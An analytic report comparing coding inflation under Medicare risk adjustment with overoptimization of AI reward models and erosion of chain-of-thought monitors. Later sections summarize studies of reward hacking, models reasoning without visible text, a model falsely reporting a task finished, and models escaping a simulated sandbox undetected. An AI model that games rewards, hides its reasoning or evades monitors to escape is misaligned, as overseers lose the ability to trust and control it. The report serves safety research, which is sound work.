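Some responses have no finite ε because they jump. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the rule predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. Insurers could cause something similar if they all had the same costs and chart reviews paid off only above a certain weight.

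### Why a stable rule can be a poor one

The stable payment of $10,000 matches the hospitals' cost exactly. A stable rule does worse when people differ in how well they can game it. Suppose a reported value equals the true value plus the rule's weight times a person's gaming ability, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. True values predict cost exactly, both quantities have a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. After a constant removes the average inflation, a rule with weight w has this squared error:

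error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

Refitting on the data that this rule produces gives a new weight of 1 / (1 + w²). If the weight starts at 1, successive refits give 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68.

| Rule | Weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on data without gaming | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable under refitting | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best linear rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Each refit finds the best weight for the current data. A weight below 0.68 would fit those data slightly worse but reduce gaming in the next round, a benefit that refitting doesn't take into account. Still, refitting removes most of the avoidable error in this example.

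If the standard deviation of gaming ability were three times as large, the weight would never settle and would end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight leads to so much gaming that the reports predict cost poorly, so the next refit cuts the weight. Most of the gaming then stops, the reports predict cost well again, and the following refit restores the high weight.

The best rule can be less cautious than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads moves toward the rule's prediction. The stable rule has a coefficient of μ/(1 − ε) and the best rule has μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's bias before the prediction influences it. If both μ and ε are 0.2, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.33. The best rule makes more extreme predictions because they partly fulfill themselves. In general, the distance between a stable rule and the best one is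 at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change from one case to another. The two are therefore close when the data barely respond to the rule.

### Coders who respond slowly

This theory assumes that the data depend only on the current rule, but in Medicare coders take years to respond. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data also depend on what came before. In one version, a share δ of the data reflects the full response to the current rule each year, and the rest stays as it was:

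dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

Gradual adjustment with δ at about 0.4 roughly fits hospital coding after 2008. In the payment example with ε at 0.5, hospitals bring their costs within $500 of the long-run level in four years if they respond at once, and in 11 years if δ is 0.4. If the payer also sets prices from two-year-old data, as CMS does with DRG weights, it takes 13 years.

This kind of delay slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for a population of several groups, each responding to an older rule than the group before it. Retraining still converges if ε is below γ/β.

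Their general condition, that ε(1 + β/γ) must be below 1, is stricter, though, because it allows for past behavior that adds to the new response. In their example, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the rule, and retraining converges only if ε is below one half. If ε is 0.6, raising the rule by 1 and keeping it there eventually raises the outcome by 1.5, so each refit changes the rule by more than the last one did. Coding might behave this way if the software and staff that insurers acquired to respond to one formula made it cheaper to respond to the next.

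Brown and colleagues also simulated strategic responses using the credit records of 18,357 people, with three groups that learned of each new rule at different times. At the two lower levels of responsiveness they tried, the rule became accurate long before its weights settled. Over the first ten rounds, the group that always responded first received about 2.4 percent more favorable predictions than the group that responded last. Insurers that adapt quickly to a new formula could gain a similar temporary advantage.

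A payer could wait for coding to settle before each refit. In the simulations, waiting often reduced the number of refits needed but always took more time. The wait would be long in Medicare Advantage, where coding was still growing after nine years under fixed weights. Izzo, Zou and Ying (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, propose a method that estimates where the population will settle before it does.

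### Refitting on the hospitals' own bills

To see what the yearly refit of the DRG weights corrects, suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients. At both, 20 patients have a complication and cost $14,000 each, and the other 80 cost $9,000 each. Hospital A codes all its patients correctly. Hospital B also records a complication for 20 of the patients who don't have one. The table shows payments in thousands of dollars.

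| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Original weights | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Original weights, base rate cut by 4.8% | 952 | 1,048 | 2,000 |
| Refitted weights, same total | 1,015 | 1,085 | 2,100 |
| Refitted weights, base rate cut by 4.8% | 967 | 1,033 | 2,000 |

The extra codes lower the average cost of a stay with a recorded complication from $14,000 to $12,333. Refitting therefore lowers the relative weight of those stays, which narrows the gap between the hospitals by about a third. With the base rate cut as well, recording a complication earns a hospital $3,333 instead of $5,000.

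Refitting doesn't recover the overpayment, because CMS rescales the new weights to keep total payments unchanged. CMS therefore had to cut its rates separately after 2008. Even after the refit and the rate cuts, Hospital B still gains from its extra codes, and a patient who really has a complication now costs a hospital $1,667 more than Medicare pays.

### Fitting on patients whose doctors have less to gain

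*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a rule's effect on the sample used to fit it from its effect on the wider population. Under the hospital formula, the same coders supply the data for fitting and for payment, so both sets of data change. In Medicare Advantage, CMS fits the formula to a fee-for-service sample, which changes much less than the private plans' data.

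If fee-for-service coding didn't respond at all, and nothing else changed, every refit would return the same weights. The rule still wouldn't be performatively stable, because a different one would fit the private plans' data better. In the gaming example above, the refits would keep returning the rule with a weight of 1, which has the largest error. A separate population does have a benefit, since it also serves as the comparison group for measuring inflation.

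CMS found that fee-for-service coding also intensified between 2019 and 2024, and calls this the main reason its proposed weights for 2027 differed from the current ones. MedPAC (2025) explains that the fitting procedure divides all of a year's fee-for-service spending among the formula's components. If doctors record more diagnoses and spending stays the same, each diagnosis tends to receive a smaller share. In the proposed formula, the average weights for lung and kidney conditions fell by 14.3 percent, while the average for diabetes didn't change and some others rose. The yearly rescaling of scores, which uses a factor of 1.079 for 2027, already offsets the rise in the average fee-for-service score but doesn't change the relative weights.

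Refitting also picks up changes that have nothing to do with coding. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that shift both in response to the rule and for outside reasons. The surge in spending on skin substitutes is one outside change. The proposed refit would have raised the average weight for skin conditions by 42.9 percent. When CMS repeated it with skin substitute prices cut by 90 percent, the increase was 9.5 percent. Yet the price cut lowered the average private-plan score by 0.1 percent, so someone checking only the average would have missed the problem.

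Most eligible people have now left fee-for-service Medicare for private plans. The remaining sample is still large enough for fitting, but a greater concern is that the people in it may differ from those who left. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study decision makers who observe outcomes only for the people they accept, as a lender observes repayment only from its borrowers. They show that retraining on those cases alone can mislead the decision maker and undermine the guarantee of convergence. CMS has a similar gap in its data because it observes fee-for-service costs only for people who don't join a private plan.

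### Fitting risk weights on private-plan data

CMS has considered fitting the risk score on the private plans' own records and has indicated that it would then drop the 5.9 percent deduction. Johnson (2026), in *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment*, calculates the effect on a plan that bids $900 a month in a county where fee-for-service spending averages $1,000. The plan's average score is 1.100 under the current formula, and it keeps 65 percent of the gap between its bid and the benchmark.

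| | Plan's score | Benchmark before risk adjustment | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula, after the deduction | 1.035 | $1,000 | $988 |
| One private-plan formula for everyone | 1.000 | $1,100 | $1,030 |
| Separate formulas for the two programs | 1.000 | $1,000 | $965 |

If CMS refits one formula for everyone, the average private-plan member scores 1.0 and the average fee-for-service patient in the county scores 0.909. CMS would divide the county's spending by that lower score to get the benchmark, so the plan would still benefit from the difference in coding. If CMS refits a separate formula for each program, both averages are 1.0 and the average difference in coding no longer affects payment.

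The separate formulas would also remove any difference in scores that reflects a real difference in health. If the plan's members really were 10 percent sicker, the correct payment in this example would be $1,030, and $965 would be too low. Johnson estimates that coding accounts for nearly all of the current difference in scores, but warns that this could change as the two populations become less alike.

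Resetting the average does little to reduce differences among plans. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026) compares two plans with equally healthy members, one of which has raised its average score from 1.035 to 1.085 by coding more. That plan receives a monthly rebate of $120 per member, and the other receives $88. If the two were the same size and CMS reset their combined average to 1.0, the rebates would fall to about $80 and $50. The plan that codes more would keep nearly all of its advantage, which is worth about as much as the bonus for a high quality rating.

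Refitting the weights could narrow or widen this gap, depending on whether the extra codes are correct. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 100 people are obese, each of them costs an extra $2,000, and fee-for-service doctors record 10 of the 40. Suppose two insurers each enroll 100 people like these. Insurer A records the same 10 cases those doctors would, and Insurer B submits 30 more codes. Obesity costs each insurer $80,000, and the table shows the payments for that cost.

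| | Fee-for-service weights | Refitted, extra codes correct | Refitted, extra codes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added for every member | $667 | $400 | $800 |
| Added for each obesity code | $1,333 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Paid to Insurer A | $80,000 | $56,000 | $80,000 |
| Paid to Insurer B | $120,000 | $104,000 | $80,000 |

Both refits get the total right. When the extra codes are false, the code no longer predicts cost and its weight falls to zero, so Insurer B gains nothing. When they are correct, the uncoded group contains fewer obese people, so the code predicts cost better. Its weight rises, which increases the reward for finding another case and leaves Insurer A underpaid by 30 percent. Fitting on private-plan data would therefore discourage false codes, but it could strengthen the incentive to search old charts for true ones.

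Johnson likewise expects that the weight for diabetes, now 0.166, could rise or fall, and that insurers would still have a reason to code more. The private plans' records omit the fixed per-patient amounts that some insurers pay doctors' groups, so CMS might have to estimate those costs using fee-for-service prices.

### What it would take to estimate ε

Published coding estimates can't show that retraining would converge, because showing this requires an upper bound on ε. The theorem requires ε to be at least as large as the response to any change in the rule, so any single comparison gives only a lower bound.

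Suppose insurers report morbid obesity, which has a weight of 0.186, for 20 percent of members, and fee-for-service doctors with nothing to gain would report it for 10 percent of the same people. Then ε is at least 0.10 / 0.186, or about 0.54. These shares are invented, and the published series are less informative because they average over all diagnoses. Published estimates of inflation in 2021 also vary from 13 to 18.6 percent, and a bound based on the highest would be more than 40 percent above one based on the lowest.

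The theorem also requires the loss to curve upward for every case. An ordinary regression on many diagnoses doesn't meet this requirement, because changing the weight on a disease a patient doesn't have leaves that patient's error unchanged. CMS could meet the requirement by adding a ridge penalty, but that would also shrink the weights.

A better estimate of ε would need individual records of diagnoses and costs for similar people under different weights, over enough years for coders to respond. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) proposes improving a rule by comparing results under slightly different versions of it, without modeling how people respond. But CMS changes its weights for the whole country at once, so each revision gives only one comparison. V28 has 115 condition categories, and testing them one after another would take centuries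 if coders needed a few years to respond to each change.

CMS could test many changes at once by randomly assigning slightly different weights to different counties, but it would then pay insurers different amounts for identical patients. Even this test would assume that coders respond to the same weights the same way each time. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify this in practice, and suggest reading their convergence results as conditional on a population that doesn't respond too strongly.

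## Measuring erosion in AI reward models and monitors

AI researchers can run the kind of test that CMS can't, optimizing copies of one language model against many different reward models, stopping at any point and starting again. But they usually lack a good measure of the outcome, because a reward model only predicts human judgments, and asking people to judge every answer costs too much.

### The standard experiment

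In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 percent of those preferences as proxies for the gold model. They then optimized a language model's answers against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

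They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored a nonsensical answer about a pothole highest, and that answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and results for single questions are erratic, though averages over many questions give smooth curves.

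Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which shows how far a model's outputs have moved from those of its starting point. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimized model is to give its answers than the original was. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling the researchers used a formula:

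KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.6. With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score R, counted from the starting model's score, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. A higher α means more real improvement early on, and a higher β means that further optimization undoes it sooner. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted well, without deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

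### Where the gold score peaks

Overoptimization begins where the gold score stops rising. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at:

d* = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

The gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/2β, which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

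For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at:

d* = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd*

All the improvement is gone when d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance to the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The table gives the real share, defined here as the rise in the gold score divided by the rise in the proxy score, for invented values of α and β. The calculation also assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with d. Gao and colleagues found this roughly true, although a straight line predicted the proxy scores less well than their curves predicted the gold scores.

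| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(0.8 − 0.2d) | d(0.5 − 0.2 log d) |
| Proxy score | d | 0.5d |
| Distance d at the peak | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Proxy score at the peak | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Real share up to the peak | 40% | 40% |
| Distance at which the gold score is back at zero | 4.0 | 12.2 |
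| Proxy score at that distance | 4.00 | 6.09 |
| Real share from the peak to that distance | −40% | −23% |

Up to the peak, 40 percent of the proxy score's rise is real. Past the peak, the real share is negative, because the gold score falls by 0.40 or 0.23 points for every further point on the proxy. A developer who saw only the proxy score would see the same steady rise before and after the peak.

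The real share of the gain also shrinks well before the peak. In the best-of-n column, 80 percent of the first small gain is real. At d = 1, 60 percent of the total gain so far is real, but only 40 percent of the next small gain will be. At the peak, 40 percent of the total gain is still real, but none of the next small gain will be.

In this example, a developer reaches the best-of-n peak with about 147 answers per question but would need 24 million to wipe out the improvement, and few people would generate that many. Overshooting with reinforcement learning takes much less computation. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would then end with no improvement.

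Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same KL divergence means different amounts of optimization in the two methods. The two distances in the table therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is safer. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

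### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Part of the lost improvement comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution. Picking answers with high proxy scores then also picks answers with lucky errors, and the expected real share is:

real share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Frankel and Kartik's formula for the accuracy of a gamed score has the same form, with differences in gaming ability in place of noise. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, 80 percent of any gain is real, which matches the start of the best-of-n column. That share doesn't change with more optimization, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall.

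Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A developer could allow for noise by discounting every gain in the proxy score by, say, a fifth, but a discount can't correct a score that rises while the answers get worse. The developer would need to collect new judgments on the new kinds of answers or optimize less.

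A third possibility is that the model being trained manipulates the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, weren't capable enough to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The warning applies to any attempt to extend the 2022 curves to today's models.

### Larger proxies and more data

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies lost accuracy more slowly. The value of β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but going through the same data four times did not.

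The size of the model being trained had little effect on overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and later evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review, cites one study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion one. It cites another in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards when the designers had specified the reward badly. A badly specified reward may contain a loophole that only a capable agent finds, whereas small models can exploit scattered errors in a learned score just as well.

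Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They measured how often GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the trained model's answer to a human one. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

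In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published a much larger version of the original experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They wanted to find out how far a developer can safely optimize against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

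Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. For large n, KL is close to log n, so the gain grows with the square root of KL, even when the judge makes no errors. The data set a second limit. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so no proxy fitted to it can do better than someone who knows the best of those 2M. Together the two limits give:

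gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the question. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a proxy gets close to this limit. Beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM), further optimization brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1 percent, that point is at a KL divergence of about 8.

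The experiment supports the theory's prediction about data. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score rose linearly with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Growth in proportion to M fitted far worse (0.571). Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for this proxy (0.990), but √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added random errors that changed a third of the labels, although R² fell to about 0.95.

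Because the limit grows this slowly, a developer needs much more data to gain a little protection. In the theoretical formula, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 40 percent. Doubling the limit would require raising the number of relevant comparisons to the fourth power. The fitted curves also include a constant, so measured gains need not follow these ratios exactly.

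Aouad and colleagues used their proxies to choose among answers a language model had already written, or to reweight those answers to imitate training with a KL penalty. They did not train the model against the proxies, and they name actual training and human preferences as the next things to test. This newest experiment is therefore better evidence of how much improvement a proxy can support than of how fast a long training run would destroy it.

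### Stopping early and refitting

The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop optimizing before the gold score peaks. Many developers instead add a KL penalty to the reward, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

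A developer can also combine several reward models and reduce the reward when they disagree, since disagreement suggests that an answer is unlike the training data. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such ensembles as a practical remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Models trained on the same data may share the same mistakes and agree on a bad answer.

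Refitting means collecting fresh judgments on the model's current answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is k times the score from one round:

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

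Refitting therefore adds βd log k. It recovers none of the improvement lost to noise, which α already reflects.

In the reinforcement learning example above, a single round that ends at a distance of 12.2 leaves the gold score at zero. Splitting the same distance into two rounds raises the score to 1.7, four rounds raise it to 3.4, and eight raise it to 5.1. Each doubling adds the same amount, so adding the second round raises the score as much as adding the fifth through eighth.

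Those diminishing returns apply only to a fixed total distance. The formula implies that a developer who keeps optimizing can move the peak k times as far away and make it k times as high, since each round starts with a fresh proxy. This can't continue indefinitely, because with more than 12 rounds at the distance in the example, the gold score would rise by more than the proxy score, which makes little sense. The formula overestimates the gain from very short rounds because its slope is infinite at the start.

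Gao and colleagues derived the benefit of refitting but did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that refitting slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round, but it relies on the same analysis. The assumption most likely to fail is that β stays constant. Later rounds may produce answers that are harder to judge, and the new reward model would then start with more errors to exploit.

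### AI judges and production training

A language model can also act as the judge, reasoning about an answer before it assigns a score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, research shows that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make these judges more robust when their scores serve as rewards.

An accurate judge can still be a weak reward. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives its top score to a random 2 percent of bad answers. If a model writes 100 bad answers, the chance that at least one gets the top score is 87 percent. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes lowers the chance to 39 percent, but it rises back to 87 percent if the model writes 400 bad answers. Optimization favors answers that the judge wrongly scores highly, so an error rate measured on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how long the judge will stay reliable. Giving the judge written criteria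 helps only to the extent that bad answers can't meet them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, outside trivial cases, optimization can exploit any proxy that doesn't rank all possible behavior exactly as the true reward does. An unexploitable proxy is therefore almost impossible to build.

Production training usually has no gold model for locating the peak. The standard is human judgment, which can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A proxy that predicted those human judgments perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior. Their curves leave out errors in human judgment, so they probably understate how far true quality falls short of the proxy score.

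Developers can also look for exploitation directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI, write that the company already uses monitors that read its models' reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The accuracy of these monitors therefore matters for reward models too.

### How to score a monitor

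Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can read this reasoning, the actions, or both. In *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

To measure it, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues created such cases in several ways. They gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so a model whose code passed the tests must have cheated. They also chose math and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and checked whether the monitor could find one of those solutions in the reasoning behind a correct answer. In other tests,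 they added something to a question, such as a hint, and checked whether the monitor could detect that the addition had influenced the answer.

Their score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = share of misconduct flagged × share of good behavior left alone

A monitor that flags 80 percent of misconduct and 5 percent of good behavior scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

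This score doesn't change just because misconduct becomes rarer. Suppose the monitor that scores 0.76 checks 1,000 cases, and 100 of them involve misconduct. It flags 80 of these and 45 innocent cases, so 64 percent of its alarms are correct. If a better-behaved model misbehaves in only 10 of 1,000 cases, the monitor flags 8 of them and about 50 innocent ones, so only 14 percent of its alarms are correct. Someone who tracked the share of correct alarms would conclude that the monitor had got worse, although it detects misconduct as well as before.

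The tests with hints can be lenient on monitors. In an example from the paper, a model follows a hint on a multiple-choice question 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It gives the hinted answer 85 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the hint. Because the researchers can't tell which of the hinted answers were guesses, they count only the 60-point difference as certainly due to the hint. A monitor that recognized three quarters of the influenced answers would therefore receive a perfect detection score.

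Guan and colleagues tested several models from OpenAI and other developers and found most of them fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning also made misconduct easier to detect. A developer could often match a larger model's performance by running a smaller one with longer reasoning and gain this benefit, though doing so used more computing.

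### Training that rewards a good monitor score

A monitor's detection rate can fall because training rewards the watched model for low suspicion scores, or because the model becomes more capable for other reasons. Only the first is erosion, since in the second case nobody is optimizing the score. A developer can address erosion by no longer rewarding low suspicion scores, but can't as readily avoid growth in capability, which is usually the purpose of the training.

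Guan and colleagues deliberately caused the first kind of decline by training models with rewards that depended directly on how the models' written reasoning looked. Their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. They describe these training methods as simple attempts, so the result shows that the tests can detect a strong effect. It doesn't show how much pressure of a milder kind would cause harm, or the smallest decline the tests can detect.

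Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than how the reasoning looks, caused much less erosion. Guan and colleagues found that it did not materially lower monitorability in the largest models they had in late 2025. This is the best evidence that heavy optimization alone does not necessarily ruin a monitor.

Developers can also create pressure by accident. Guan and colleagues mention penalties on long reasoning, which developers may add to save computing but which can remove the steps a monitor relies on. Some safety methods could have a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results. The brief says this may require training the reasoning itself, and might be worth doing even if monitorability suffers.

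Discarding the models that a monitor flags can also make the monitor less informative. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, 4 of which misbehave, and a monitor flags 3 of those 4 and none of the others. Discarding the flagged versions lowers the share that misbehave from 20 percent to 6 percent. But the monitor missed the one bad version that remains, so its detection rate falls from 75 percent among the original versions to zero among the remaining ones. The developer would need a different test to find that last bad version.

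Training might also be able to improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes it an objective of the later stages of training. The risk, as with any proxy, is that a model that learns to satisfy one monitor may not be easier for another to read. Guan and colleagues raised monitorability without retraining by asking models follow-up questions and showing the monitor the extra reasoning. Letting a weaker monitor reason for longer also helped it monitor a stronger model.

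### Models that need less written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring useful but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to weaken without intervention. In a second AISI report that December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

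*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, gives the main figures from the December report. AISI measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take a strong math competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take the student about 40 minutes. Press reports had already raised the issue in September, when safety researchers described signs that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

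This change in what models can do doesn't by itself lower any detection rate, because a model may still write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to. But it increases the number of tasks on which a monitor could find no reasoning to read. Guan and colleagues found a small example of this weakness in 2025, when their monitors missed some cases in which a model falsely reported that it had finished a task, probably because such a simple lie requires no written reasoning.

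Another warning sign is a model's ability to control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models followed instructions about the content of their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same study, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.9 percent for instructions about its final answers. Control increased with model size but decreased with more reinforcement learning.

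In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this kind of control. This seems to conflict with the March result, but both could be true, since different kinds of reinforcement learning may have different effects. The November study also found that models are better at reasoning without writing it down if they were better at predicting text before any further training, or if their architecture has certain changes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI likewise found that recent models had more control than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words.

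In AISI's most direct test of detection, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI system can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. With the weakest protections, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The increase isn't uniform, since the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not disclose, had a rate of 32 percent.

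The 45 percent figure excludes the cases in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of the total, so undetected escapes happened in about 16 percent of all cases. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The 45 percent also depends on how often an attempt succeeds, as a comparison using hypothetical success rates shows, so it is not the share of escapes that the monitor missed either.

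| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 20% | 75% |
| Successful attempts the monitor misses | 60% | 60% |
| Attempts that succeed without an alarm | 12% | 45% |

The last row nearly quadruples even though the monitor is exactly as good as before. The rise AISI measured is a real increase in risk, but it could come from more capable models, a weaker monitor or both. To distinguish these causes, AISI would have to report detection rates among successful attempts alone.

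Even those rates would not show why a monitor had weakened, because successive models differ in training as well as capability. OpenAI's November study comes closer to separating the causes because it examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data separately. But it measures how well models can reason without writing and control what they write, which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for monitorability.

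## Carrying the Medicare estimates over to AI

Under a fixed formula, gross inflation in private plans has grown by about 1.5 points a year. No published study appears to have used that figure to predict how long a reward model or monitor will stay accurate. Kaur and colleagues come closest with their model of how insurers respond to the risk score, but it covers one response to one formula, its cost matrix is a stand-in built from reported coding differences, and they don't extend it to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economics of incentives to AI training, but it is theoretical and includes no measurements. The conversions and comparisons below are therefore this report's own calculations.

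### What in AI training counts as a year

To convert points per year into points per training step, an analyst has to decide what corresponds to a year. A payment year gives insurers one chance to respond to the weights, much as a training step adjusts a model once. But thousands of coders also adapt to a fixed rule during that year, which is more like a whole training run. If the time between revisions matters most, a run corresponds to about ten years, since CMS began phasing in its last two major formulas in 2014 and 2024. An analyst could also use calendar time.

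The table converts 1.5 points a year for a run of 6,000 steps, the length of the runs in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). The last row assumes the run takes two days.

| Clock | Assumed match | Points per step | Points over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
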